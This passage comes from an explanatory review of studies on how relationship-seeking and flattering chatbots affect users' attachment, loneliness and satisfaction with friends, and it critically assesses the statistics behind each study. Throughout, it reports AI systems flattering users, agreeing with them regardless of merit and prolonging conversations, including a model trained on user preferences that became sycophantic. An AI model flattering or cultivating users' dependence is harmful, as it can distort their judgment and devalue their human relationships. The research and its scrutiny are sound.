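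The number was 28 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. The researchers then compared people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version, the combination most like a companion app, to people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. For this comparison the number was 12, which corresponds to a difference in risk of a little over eight percentage points. The first group's risk was still about 26 or 27 percent, so the number fell mainly because the comparison group's risk was lower, at about 18 percent.

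"Harm" is a strong word for this, because people were sorted only by the direction of their changes. Someone whose sadness rose slightly and whose ratings fell slightly counts as much as someone who became miserable. The 23.4 percent is also not evidence of a distinct kind of user. Wanting rose in 68.2 percent of people and liking fell in 42.5 percent, so if the two were unrelated, 29 percent of people would have been in that group by chance. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The trial does establish the difference between the randomised groups, which also appears when the researchers use the size of each person's changes instead of their direction.

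A review by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo sets a stricter standard for such labels. As Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they examined twelve studies of bonds with robots and chatbots and found that none established true attachment or a behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and is distressed by separation. Kirk's team measured separation distress directly, and came close to measuring whether people turn to the AI in distress by asking if they wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other things or carrying on despite harm. A study that pays people to take part in a fixed daily session can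 hardly observe any of these signs of problematic use.

### Health after four weeks

Participants completed standard questionnaires before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score, covering depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and a social health score, covering loneliness and social connectedness.

Relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of −0.02 standard deviations) or social health (0.05). The trial was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, and the 95 percent confidence intervals make effects larger than 0.13 standard deviations in either direction unlikely. People came to see the relationship-seeking versions as more of a friend, felt better understood by them and were sadder to lose them, so a company that surveyed its users about their bond with the product would have considered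 these versions a success. But the people who used them did not become measurably less lonely than people with a cold and formal version.

As in the shorter experiments, people felt more positive right after talking to a relationship-seeking version than to a relationship-avoiding one, here by 2.9 points. The improvement in mood from talking to the relationship-seeking version shrank over the month.

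After a month, people who discussed their feelings and personal lives had emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. This is a very small difference, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, and the statistical evidence for it is not strong (p = 0.037). The direction is still surprising, because people use such services to feel better.

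Comparing the two trials suggests where the gap came from. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations as after a single conversation, but 0.16 standard deviations better after a month of political ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore call the emotional conversations an *opportunity cost*, because people lost the benefit of doing something better with the time. If that is right, talking with a chatbot about political topics such as housing policy is mildly good for people, a surprising result that should be replicated. However, participants were not randomised between the two trials, and people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session.

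These results don't show whether relationship-seeking AI harms a person's social life. Everyone in the randomised comparison used AI, so it would not reveal a change common to all the versions, such as the rise in loneliness that Fréget and colleagues found. Each participant also talked to the AI for at most three and a half hours in total, less than Tomasz spends with his chatbot every week. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the most likely harm is heavy use crowding out healthier activities, but ten minutes a day does not crowd out much, and they did not report how much time people spent with friends.

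Participants with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging than others did, yet expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship afterwards. This would worry anyone who judges AI companions by demand. Heavy users of AI also reported more separation distress and a much stronger intention to seek its company. Both patterns held across versions of the AI, so they may reflect participants' existing traits more than any effect of the relationship-seeking models.

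### Why the peak is at a moderate dose

Ratings, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship were all highest at around λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, so more warmth did not always have more effect. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the *uncanny valley*, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that talks about its childhood may strike users as absurd. The researchers tested only five values of λ, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

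The researchers take the result as a sign that people have some psychological defences against overtly social AI. Those defences offer limited protection, because a developer who trains a model on users' ratings has no reason to go past the point where ratings are highest, and in this trial the most appealing dose also produced the most attachment.

### What first impressions do to training

Developers usually collect preferences after a single exchange or conversation, when relationship-seeking AI has its largest advantage. Suppose a developer is choosing between a warm model and a plain one whose slightly better advice is worth 6 points to users on the same scale. Users would prefer the warm model after one session, when warmth adds 11 points, but the plain one after twenty, when warmth adds only 4. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would therefore choose the model that users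 end up preferring less.

At the rates in the trial, the advantage would still be more than 9 points even after a working week, so week-long A/B tests like those Meta ran on its AI characters would miss most of the decline.

Long-term ratings are a better target, but participants still rated the relationship-seeking models higher on the last day. A developer who waited a month would overrate relationship-seeking less but might well choose it anyway, even though it did not measurably reduce users' loneliness. Asking a different question would have made more difference, because participants rated the two kinds of model as equally *helpful* throughout the month.

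Ordinary users might not use a plain model long enough to grow to like it. Participants were paid to return to theirs, but ordinary users can delete an app they find cold.

### Are released models becoming more relationship-seeking?

Kirk and colleagues also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 0 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama with a steering multiplier of 0.27, about halfway between the unsteered version and the version that affected people most.

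Records of real conversations show a similar pattern. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, donated by 300 regular users. ChatGPT presented itself in humanlike terms in 47.1 percent of its messages, and the rate doubled over the period. Users also asked it more about health and mental health over time, which may explain part of the increase.

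Not all newer models continue the trend. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared eight models with human supporters in conversations where a person gradually opens up. All eight did more than the humans to keep the person engaged, and agreed with the person more. But one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored below the humans for anthropomorphism, or humanlike self-presentation. A model can evidently stop claiming feelings and still work to prolong a conversation, so changes in opposite directions may not show up in a single score for relationship-seeking.

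Developers appear to have a good deal of control over this. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had an AI play users who became steadily more attached to a chatbot over as many as twelve turns, such as a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk. They tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Models from the same company responded similarly regardless of size, but responses differed considerably between companies. Singh and colleagues infer that companies' training choices matter more than model size. The two AI judges that scored the conversations broadly agreed on the models' ranking, but reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 tests of whether a user's growing attachment made a given model more encouraging. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any estimate of how much more encouraging a particular model becomes.

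## How flattering AI changes satisfaction with friends and family

The month-long British trial could not separate the effects of warmth and flattery, and it did not report how much time people spent with their friends. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied flattery while keeping the instructions on tone the same, and asked people both how much time they spent with others and how satisfying they found it. The paper covers five studies of 3,075 American adults, run between January and April 2026. The researchers preregistered all five, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that came out well.

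Every version of the AI ran on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to agree with users and support their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because language models tend to affirm users even without instructions, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating phrases from the neutral version's replies. Two of the studies added a challenging version that looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. If a woman wrote that she had skipped her cousin's wedding after a quarrel, the sycophantic AI might tell her she was right to protect herself, while the neutral one might describe how she and her cousin could each see the situation.

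The sycophantic version affirmed people whether they were right or wrong, so some of its support was deserved. The studies therefore test the effects of constant agreement. An AI that agreed only with people who were right might affect those people in the same way.

### What people want from friends and what a flattering AI provides

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important four kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and the others rated how important the same kinds would be in a conversation with an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed such a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI, then rated how much of each kind of support it gave them.

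| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI (*d*) | How much more the sycophantic AI gave than the neutral one (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 (could be chance) | 0.07 (could be chance) |

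Flattery added most to the two kinds of support people mainly look for in friends and family, and made no detectable difference to the advice. People said they did not particularly want emotional support from an AI, but they noticed when they got it. The second study compared two AIs, so it does not show that the sycophantic AI comforted people as well as a friend would have.

### Expectations after one conversation

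The third study tested whether this support changes how people approach their friends. Each of the 592 participants named a person they would normally ask for advice, discussed their situation with one of the two AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person they had named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

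Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from an AI makes getting it from a person seem like hard work. Another possibility is that participants expected a friend to disagree because the AI had just told them they were right, and they did not look forward to arguing. Nobody in the study went on to have the conversation with their confidant, so we don't know whether it would have taken more effort.

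### Three weeks of personal advice

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group with no AI. The three AI groups had four conversations a week, choosing from topics such as relationships, careers and everyday habits. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

Participants with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. Time spent with other people did not differ detectably between the groups (*d* = −0.03). When they wanted personal advice, the sycophantic group also preferred friends and family to the AI by a smaller margin than the neutral group did, with a difference of 0.37 points.

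Feeling understood by other people usually improves relationships and how people see themselves. The researchers looked for similar benefits from feeling understood by AI but found none. The sycophantic group felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did, and showed no more intellectual humility (roughly, a willingness to accept that one might be wrong).

### Did the AI raise the standard for friends?

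Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people became less satisfied because the AI had come so close to their friends. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, this gap was only 0.13 points. The researchers used mediation analysis, the same method De Freitas's team applied to feeling heard, to estimate how much of the difference in satisfaction came from the narrower gap. In its simplest form, the method divides an effect in two:

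total effect = (a × b) + direct effect

Here *a* is how much the sycophantic AI changed the gap, and *b* is how much more satisfied people were for each extra point of gap, among those using the same AI. The product *a* × *b* is the *indirect effect*, the part of the AI's effect on satisfaction that runs through the gap. The researchers estimated it at −0.079 points, or 41 percent of the total effect of −0.19. The AI narrowed the gap by 0.43 points, so *b* must be about 0.18.

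The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.135 to −0.029, or roughly 70 to 15 percent of the total effect. The remaining direct effect was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the indirect effect and may not be zero.

Mediation analysis can show that the data fit a proposed mechanism. The explanation would have failed if the sycophantic AI had not narrowed the gap, or if the gap had been unrelated to satisfaction. But the method cannot establish that narrowing the gap causes people to be less satisfied. The researchers could not randomise the gap itself, just as feeling heard could not be randomised in De Freitas's experiment. So *b* is only a correlation, and anything that affects both the gap and satisfaction can distort it.

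One such distortion probably comes from differences in how understood people feel by their families. Suppose Tomasz feels understood by his family at 6 out of 7 and by the chatbot at 5, while a colleague with a more distant family gives ratings of 4 and 5. Subtracting the chatbot's rating from the family's gives a gap of 1 for Tomasz and −1 for his colleague. Tomasz is probably also more satisfied with his social life, but the reason is his family, since both men rate the chatbot the same. Differences like this would create a link between the gap and satisfaction even if nobody ever compared their friends with an AI.

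The sycophantic AI, however, narrowed the gap mainly by making people feel better understood by the AI. The calculation may therefore multiply a change in how people see the AI by a correlation that comes from how they see their families. Feeling understood by the AI did not explain the fall in satisfaction by itself, which Ibrahim and colleagues take as a sign that the comparison matters. But the same result would be expected if satisfaction depended only on how well understood people felt by friends and family. A better test would check whether, among people who feel equally well understood by their friends, those who feel better understood by the AI are less satisfied.

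The researchers attributed 59 percent of the shift in whom people would ask for advice to feeling understood by the AI, 48 percent to finding the conversations helpful and 34 percent to feeling good afterwards. These percentages add up to 141 because they overlap. People who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful and pleasant, and the researchers analysed each factor separately, so the shared part is counted more than once.

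### Other reasons people might be less satisfied

The flattering AI might also have turned people against their friends and relatives. Someone who complains about a sister for three weeks to an AI that always agrees may end up thinking worse of her. In a further study of 1,099 people, the researchers found that a single conversation with the flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. Twelve conversations might still have these effects.

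Bad advice could also explain the lower satisfaction. The sycophantic AI's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other versions' advice, and people said they were more likely to follow it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that, in separate experiments, people who took such advice about conflicts became less likely to apologise and more convinced that they were right. If someone refuses to apologise for three weeks, their time with friends and family may become less pleasant. They would then be less satisfied even if their standards had not changed.

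Ibrahim and colleagues describe the shift as perceptual rather than behavioural because time with others stayed the same. But people can spend the same amount of time together and treat each other worse. Ratings from participants' friends, who did not know which AI the participant was using, would help distinguish a change in standards from a change in behaviour.

### How strong the evidence is

A difference of 0.19 points is about what one would see if one person in five answered one point lower and everyone else answered as before. Both groups were still well above the midpoint of the scale. In standard deviations the difference is 0.20, so about 58 percent of people with the neutral AI were more satisfied than the average person with the sycophantic one, compared with 50 percent if flattery made no difference. This is only a little above 0.15, which Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026)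 set as the smallest effect of interest for a later experiment on sycophancy in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. An effect of this size would hardly be noticeable in one family, though it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasted.

Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The researchers planned in advance to measure it, but it was not one of their four primary outcomes. Feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and a tendency to rate oneself above others were three of those four, and they showed no clear effect. The fourth was the shift in whom people would ask for advice. If researchers test ten unrelated outcomes, none of which has really changed, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual threshold is about 40 percent. The reported p-value of 0.022 is corrected for comparing several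 AI versions, but not for every outcome the researchers measured. A second trial with satisfaction as its main outcome would be much more useful than further analysis of this one.

A more serious problem is that the main results give no satisfaction score for the control group, which used no AI and answered only the first and last surveys. The 0.19 points are therefore a difference between two kinds of AI, with at least two possible explanations. Flattery may have lowered satisfaction from about 5.70, or people may normally be at about 5.51 and the neutral AI may have raised their satisfaction. An AI that lays out both sides of a quarrel may help people get on with each other, and a few weeks of replies with all the warmth removed could make friends seem better by comparison.

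The paper compares general wellbeing with and without AI use, and finds weak evidence of a small benefit from using AI, whichever version people had. So participants in the sycophantic group were probably not in a worse mood than if they had never taken part. It is still unknown whether they valued their friends less than they would have without AI.

### Devaluation without displacement

If the finding holds, it is the clearest experimental evidence so far that an AI can make people value human contact less without reducing how much of it they have. A researcher who only counted Tomasz's calls to his sister would miss such a change.

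The trial is weaker evidence that AI doesn't reduce the time people spend socialising. It compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI, so it would miss any reduction that both caused. Such a reduction is possible, since *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks spent more time socialising.

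Devaluation could also lead to displacement later, as people make less effort to see those whose company they enjoy less. The third study gives some reason to expect this, because people who felt they had already talked enough seem less likely to call a friend. But over the three weeks, they evidently still saw their friends as much as other participants did. People often meet out of habit or because they live together, and they may keep having dinner together long after they stop telling each other about their problems.

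Long-term users describe devaluation more vividly. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, some for more than a year. The relationships raised their expectations of future partners and left them less interested in finding one. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), an interview study of Chinese women with an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, calls this the "ideal partner effect". In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), one participant preferred AI to friends partly because "I need not consider AI's preferences". If part of the value of friendship lies in caring about someone else, as Lott and Hasselberger argue, this participant saw the lack of something valuable as an advantage.

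These interviews cannot show how common such changes are. Nor can they show whether the AI caused them, since many of Chen and Hiniker's participants turned to an AI because they already lacked support from other people. But the interviews do show that a higher standard is not always bad. Some of the young adults said they had gained the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. A person who leaves a contemptuous boyfriend after learning what it's like to be listened to values that relationship less, and is probably right to. A higher standard does harm when even good friends don't meet it, such as expecting them to agree with everything or answer at three in the morning.

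### Whether users prefer flattery

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the one in three expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging AI tended to praise its objectivity.

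Each conversation lasted only three turns, so participants were giving first impressions, which in the British trial favoured warm models more than later ratings did. In the experiments on apologies, people also preferred the agreeable AI, even though it made them less empathetic (Stanford University, 2026). A developer who trains a model on such choices will tend to get flattery, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The choices would favour models that make users feel understood, which may be what makes their friends less satisfying. Training on this proxy for good relationships could therefore harm the relationships users already have.

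Two other experiments suggest that people want only so much flattery from AI. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people used one of four versions of a model to discuss policy or get feedback on an email. People found a version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated two deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 percent of the time on one benchmark. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people consulted an AI about tasks such as investing money or giving some away. They found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and weaker evidence suggests they were also less willing to use it again.

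These results are compatible with the 54.6 percent. The neutral AI in the fifth study offered less validation than any ordinary chatbot, so participants were partly choosing between flattery and none at all. People also want different things when they are upset about their marriage than when they are choosing investments. The experiments suggest that developers have little to gain by making today's models much more flattering, but could lose users by removing the existing flattery.

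People also differ in how they feel about flattery from AI. Among LGBTQ+ people interviewed for *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), some called chatbots "pandering", while those who valued constant agreement often had no comparable support from other people. In the three-week study, the strength of people's social networks made no detectable difference to any of the main outcomes, so the study gave no evidence that flattery does more harm to people with few friends. Their agreeableness and initial trust in AI made no detectable difference either.

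Warning people about the flattery does not seem to stop it from affecting them. In the warning-label experiment, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict, and some saw a banner saying that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner made them trust the AI a little less, but they felt just as understood and were no more willing to make amends.

### From three weeks to years

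The effect may grow after three weeks, or it may fade, and the trial's evidence is mixed. The shift in who people would ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-time change than a gradual one. But people felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic version. If that continued, they would soon feel better understood by the AI than by the people in their lives.

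In the British trial, by contrast, people felt less understood and connected as the month went on, and the decline was faster with the warmer models. Half of those participants were talking about politics, and the questions were not identical, so the trials do not strictly contradict each other. But they differ on the trend that matters most for a forecast, and it would be rash to project either trend five years ahead.

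Ordinary use also differs from the trial in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The participants had twelve conversations with an AI that kept no memory of earlier ones. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that an AI with a memory could make people feel known with even less effort, perhaps without any flattery, although memory made little difference in the British trial. Ordinary users can also leave when they tire of the praise, so those who stay will be the ones who like it, and it may affect them more than it did the average participant.

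Longer studies have not been randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up Character.AI users after an average of 12 months and linked sustained companionship with lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with people. Participants chose how much to use the app, and only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey.

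## Heavy use, loneliness and time with other people

People who talk to chatbots a lot tend to be lonelier and to see less of other people. This could be because AI displaces human contact, or because people turn to AI when they have nobody else to talk to. Suppose Tomasz's forty minutes a night grow to two hours during the same winter in which he stops seeing his colleagues. A survey in the spring would find a heavy user with little company, but it wouldn't show whether the heavier use or the isolation came first.

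Loneliness may lead to heavy use, rather than the other way round. Researchers call this *reverse causation*. Another problem is *selection*: heavy users, or the people who stay in a study until the end, may differ from everyone else to begin with. Randomised trials avoid both problems, but only for the factors that researchers assign at random.

### Assigned conditions and chosen minutes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also let some people talk about anything, gave some a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and gave others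 a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

Beyond the five minutes, people decided for themselves how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 minute to almost 28. The study randomly assigned people to voice or text, but not to light or heavy use, so its results for heavy use are as open to reverse causation as those of an ordinary survey.

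The table shows how people's final scores differed with daily use, among people who had started with the same score.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference for each standard deviation of extra daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | +0.11 |
| Problematic (compulsive or harmful) use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

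These differences are very small. The loneliness score is the average of eight questions, so the mean score would rise by 0.03 if a quarter of people moved up one step on one question and nobody else changed. Someone three standard deviations above the average in daily use would score only about 0.1 higher, which is less than one step on one question.

The questionnaire on socialising is also not very sensitive to displacement. One question is how many relatives people see or hear from at least once a month. If Tomasz rang his sister once a month instead of once a week, his answer would stay the same.

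When Fang and colleagues ran a model that allows for repeated answers from the same person, no randomly assigned condition made a reliable difference to any of the four outcomes, but heavier users were still lonelier. Their main regression did show small differences between conditions. People with either voice ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people with text, and people with personal topics ended it 0.03 points lonelier than people who could talk about anything. But the table for that regression lists 981 participants and 4,896 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the model has. Counting each person five times, once per survey, gives exactly that number (981 × 5 − 9 = 4,896) and makes chance differences look more certain than they are.

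Both models also compare people with equal daily use, which undoes some of the randomisation. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the text group, but six minutes was typical with the engaging voice. Comparing the two mixes the effect of the voice with the difference between keen and ordinary users. The finding that voice loses its advantages at high use has the same weakness, because the researchers did not assign anyone to high use.

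The engaging voice led some people to use the chatbot for nearly two more minutes a day, for reasons unrelated to how lonely they were, and they did not end up lonelier. This is only slight evidence against the idea that more time with a chatbot causes loneliness, because two extra minutes a day would probably have very little effect even if the idea were true.

Across the whole trial, both loneliness and socialising fell by about 0.02 points a week. Every participant used AI, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot caused these changes or whether people's social lives had changed with the season.

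According to an AI classifier, the text version reminded users of the value of human connection in 23 percent of its messages and suggested social activities in 15 percent, more often than either voice version. Yet in this exploratory comparison, text users did not report more socialising than voice users. Such reminders are a popular remedy but may achieve little by themselves, although the versions differed in many other ways too.

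Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial appear in the results. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages a session. Their findings therefore describe people who were willing to keep talking to a chatbot every day for a month, mostly for only a few minutes.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

A smaller trial had the comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 finished.

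The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, which the researchers measured with 18 questions about things like belonging to a community and enjoying time with others. They also did not differ in how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships.

This is reassuring about large effects over three weeks, but not about small ones. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would usually have missed a difference as small as the 0.20 that Ibrahim and colleagues found for flattery and satisfaction with friends. For the same reason, it does not contradict the French trial in which Fréget and colleagues found that assigned chats made people lonelier.

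The groups did differ in one respect, their desire for connection. On days 7 and 14, it was stronger among the Replika users, who averaged about 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the people playing word games. The difference had gone by day 21. If AI companions removed the loneliness that drives people to seek company, as Bloom fears, one would expect the Replika users to report a weaker desire for connection. But the questions were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and didn't mention other people, so the Replika users may have wanted to call a friend or to spend more time with Replika.

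People who most wanted company on the first day were more likely to see Replika as humanlike. Those who saw it that way also believed it had improved their relationships with family and friends, and by day 21 this correlation was strong (0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But they did not score higher on the social health questionnaire.

Some of this correlation may come from a general tendency to give high answers. People in the control group who attributed a mind to the word games also reported a more positive social effect from them after a week.

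### Four surveys in a year

Three or four weeks may be too short for a friendship to fade. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year about their loneliness and how much they used chatbots socially. Unlike the UBC trial with Sam, which Elizabeth Dunn also worked on, this study did not assign participants anything to do.

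Repeated surveys help with reverse causation because researchers can check which change came first. A simple version of the idea uses two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier loneliness

If chatbots make people lonelier, *b* should be above zero, and if loneliness leads people to use chatbots, *d* should be above zero. Both effects can occur at once.

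Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader scale of social connection. The answers differed:

| Measure | Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use later? | Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader scale) | Yes | No significant link |

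The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. A public body using the single question would have concluded that chatbot use predicts later harm, but with the broader scale it would have found no clear sign of this.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports Dunn's explanation that the broader scale captures something closer to a stable self-image, which four months of chatbot use would hardly change. That is plausible, because people can feel isolated this month without concluding that they are badly connected in general. Alternatively, the two results may barely differ, since one link can reach statistical significance while another of similar size just misses it.

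Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions. Knowing which change came first does not rule out a shared cause. Suppose Tomasz hears in January that his sister will emigrate in April. He starts talking to the chatbot more that month and is lonelier in May. Although his chatbot use increased first, he would have become lonelier without it because his sister left.

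If both links are causal, they form a vicious circle, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use to more loneliness. If the effects are small, the circle doesn't escalate. In a made-up example, one extra standard deviation of use makes someone 0.05 standard deviations lonelier, and one standard deviation of loneliness adds 0.05 standard deviations of use. The initial increase in use then leads, through loneliness, to only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, standard deviations of further use. The circle would escalate only in people who react much more strongly than average, and the average result for 2,000 people cannot show whether such people exist.

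What people use a chatbot for may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment by Dunn's team, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, and the others talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. They rated it no differently from the others, so the AI's supportive manner did not make the real conversation worse for them. Here AI use led to more human contact, but a measure of total chatbot use would count it together with evenings people spend chatting with an AI instead of going out.

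### Character.AI users at a single point in time

General surveys include many people who rarely use a chatbot for company. A team at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon instead surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the survey in August 2026.

Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the app more intensively had higher wellbeing. But people who used it mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than people who used it just as intensively for other reasons, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This is a substantial gap, similar to how much lower single people's wellbeing was than that of people in relationships. Two other indicators of companionship use, one from users' descriptions of their chatbots and one from donated chat logs, were also associated with lower wellbeing.

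The gap was larger among people who confided more in their chatbots. Between humans, opening up usually goes with closeness and better wellbeing. Among users who came mainly for companionship, however, those more willing to share personal matters had lower wellbeing, while among the other users they had slightly higher wellbeing. This pattern was clear only when the researchers used people's stated main reason for using the app, not the descriptions.

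Reverse causation is a serious possibility here, as the donated chats suggest. Of the conversations with a lot of self-disclosure, 61 percent dealt with emotional distress, 18 percent with suicidal thoughts and 17.5 percent with substance use. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was very probably in distress before opening the app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people with low wellbeing may both seek companionship from chatbots and confide in them more.

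They also tested whether an AI companion might make up for a lack of friends. If it did, the wellbeing gap between people with few and many close contacts should be smaller among companionship users. The gap was about the same, and a test designed to establish that a difference is negligible supported this. The result also means that companionship use was not linked to especially low wellbeing among people with few friends.

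The university's own summary gives a different impression. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing, and that such users felt lonelier *after* seeking support from chatbots. A survey at a single point in time cannot show what people felt afterwards. On intense use, the paper's regression points the other way. If *n* is the size of someone's network, in standard deviations above or below the average, the regression estimates that each standard deviation of extra intensity goes with a difference in wellbeing of

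0.25 − 0.11*n*.

This is 0.36 for someone with a small network (*n* = −1) and 0.14 for someone with a large one (*n* = 1). More intensive users reported higher wellbeing in both groups, and the difference was larger among people with few close contacts.

Zhang and colleagues read the same figures differently, as a sign that friends do less for the wellbeing of heavy users. Both readings fit the data, and neither makes intense use look worse for isolated people, though it may not be good for them either. The intensity scale includes being proud to tell people about using chatbots, and a person who is proud of a hobby probably feels better about other things too.

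Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did predict it. Problematic use is a partly circular predictor, because scales for it usually include questions about whether the habit has already caused trouble in someone's life.

### The same users a year later

The Character.AI team then invited its participants back, and 439 returned. *Living with AI Companions* compares their original answers with those they gave about a year later, by which time 108 of them had stopped using chatbots.

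Use tended to become more personal. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described theirs in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. A year later, people who had used the app intensively at the start also confided in it more and used it more for company, whatever their original reason for using it.

The second survey added a question about how much time per day people had spent with others in person over the past week, with six answers from "less than 10 minutes" to "more than 3 hours". The researchers could then split the link between chatbot use and wellbeing into two parts, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did for satisfaction with friends. In standard deviations, the results for intensity of use were:

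- People who used chatbots more spent less time with others (−0.17).
- People who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14).
- The part of the link that runs through time with others is therefore −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02.
- The rest of the link is −0.06.

The abstract of *Living with AI Companions* states that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links with wellbeing, but by these figures it explained less than a third. The stronger wording probably arose because the remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that does not show that it is zero. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the remainder was −0.11 and clearly significant, while the part explained by time with others stayed at about −0.02. If chatbot use does lower wellbeing, most of the effect must come about in some other way, possibly through devaluation.

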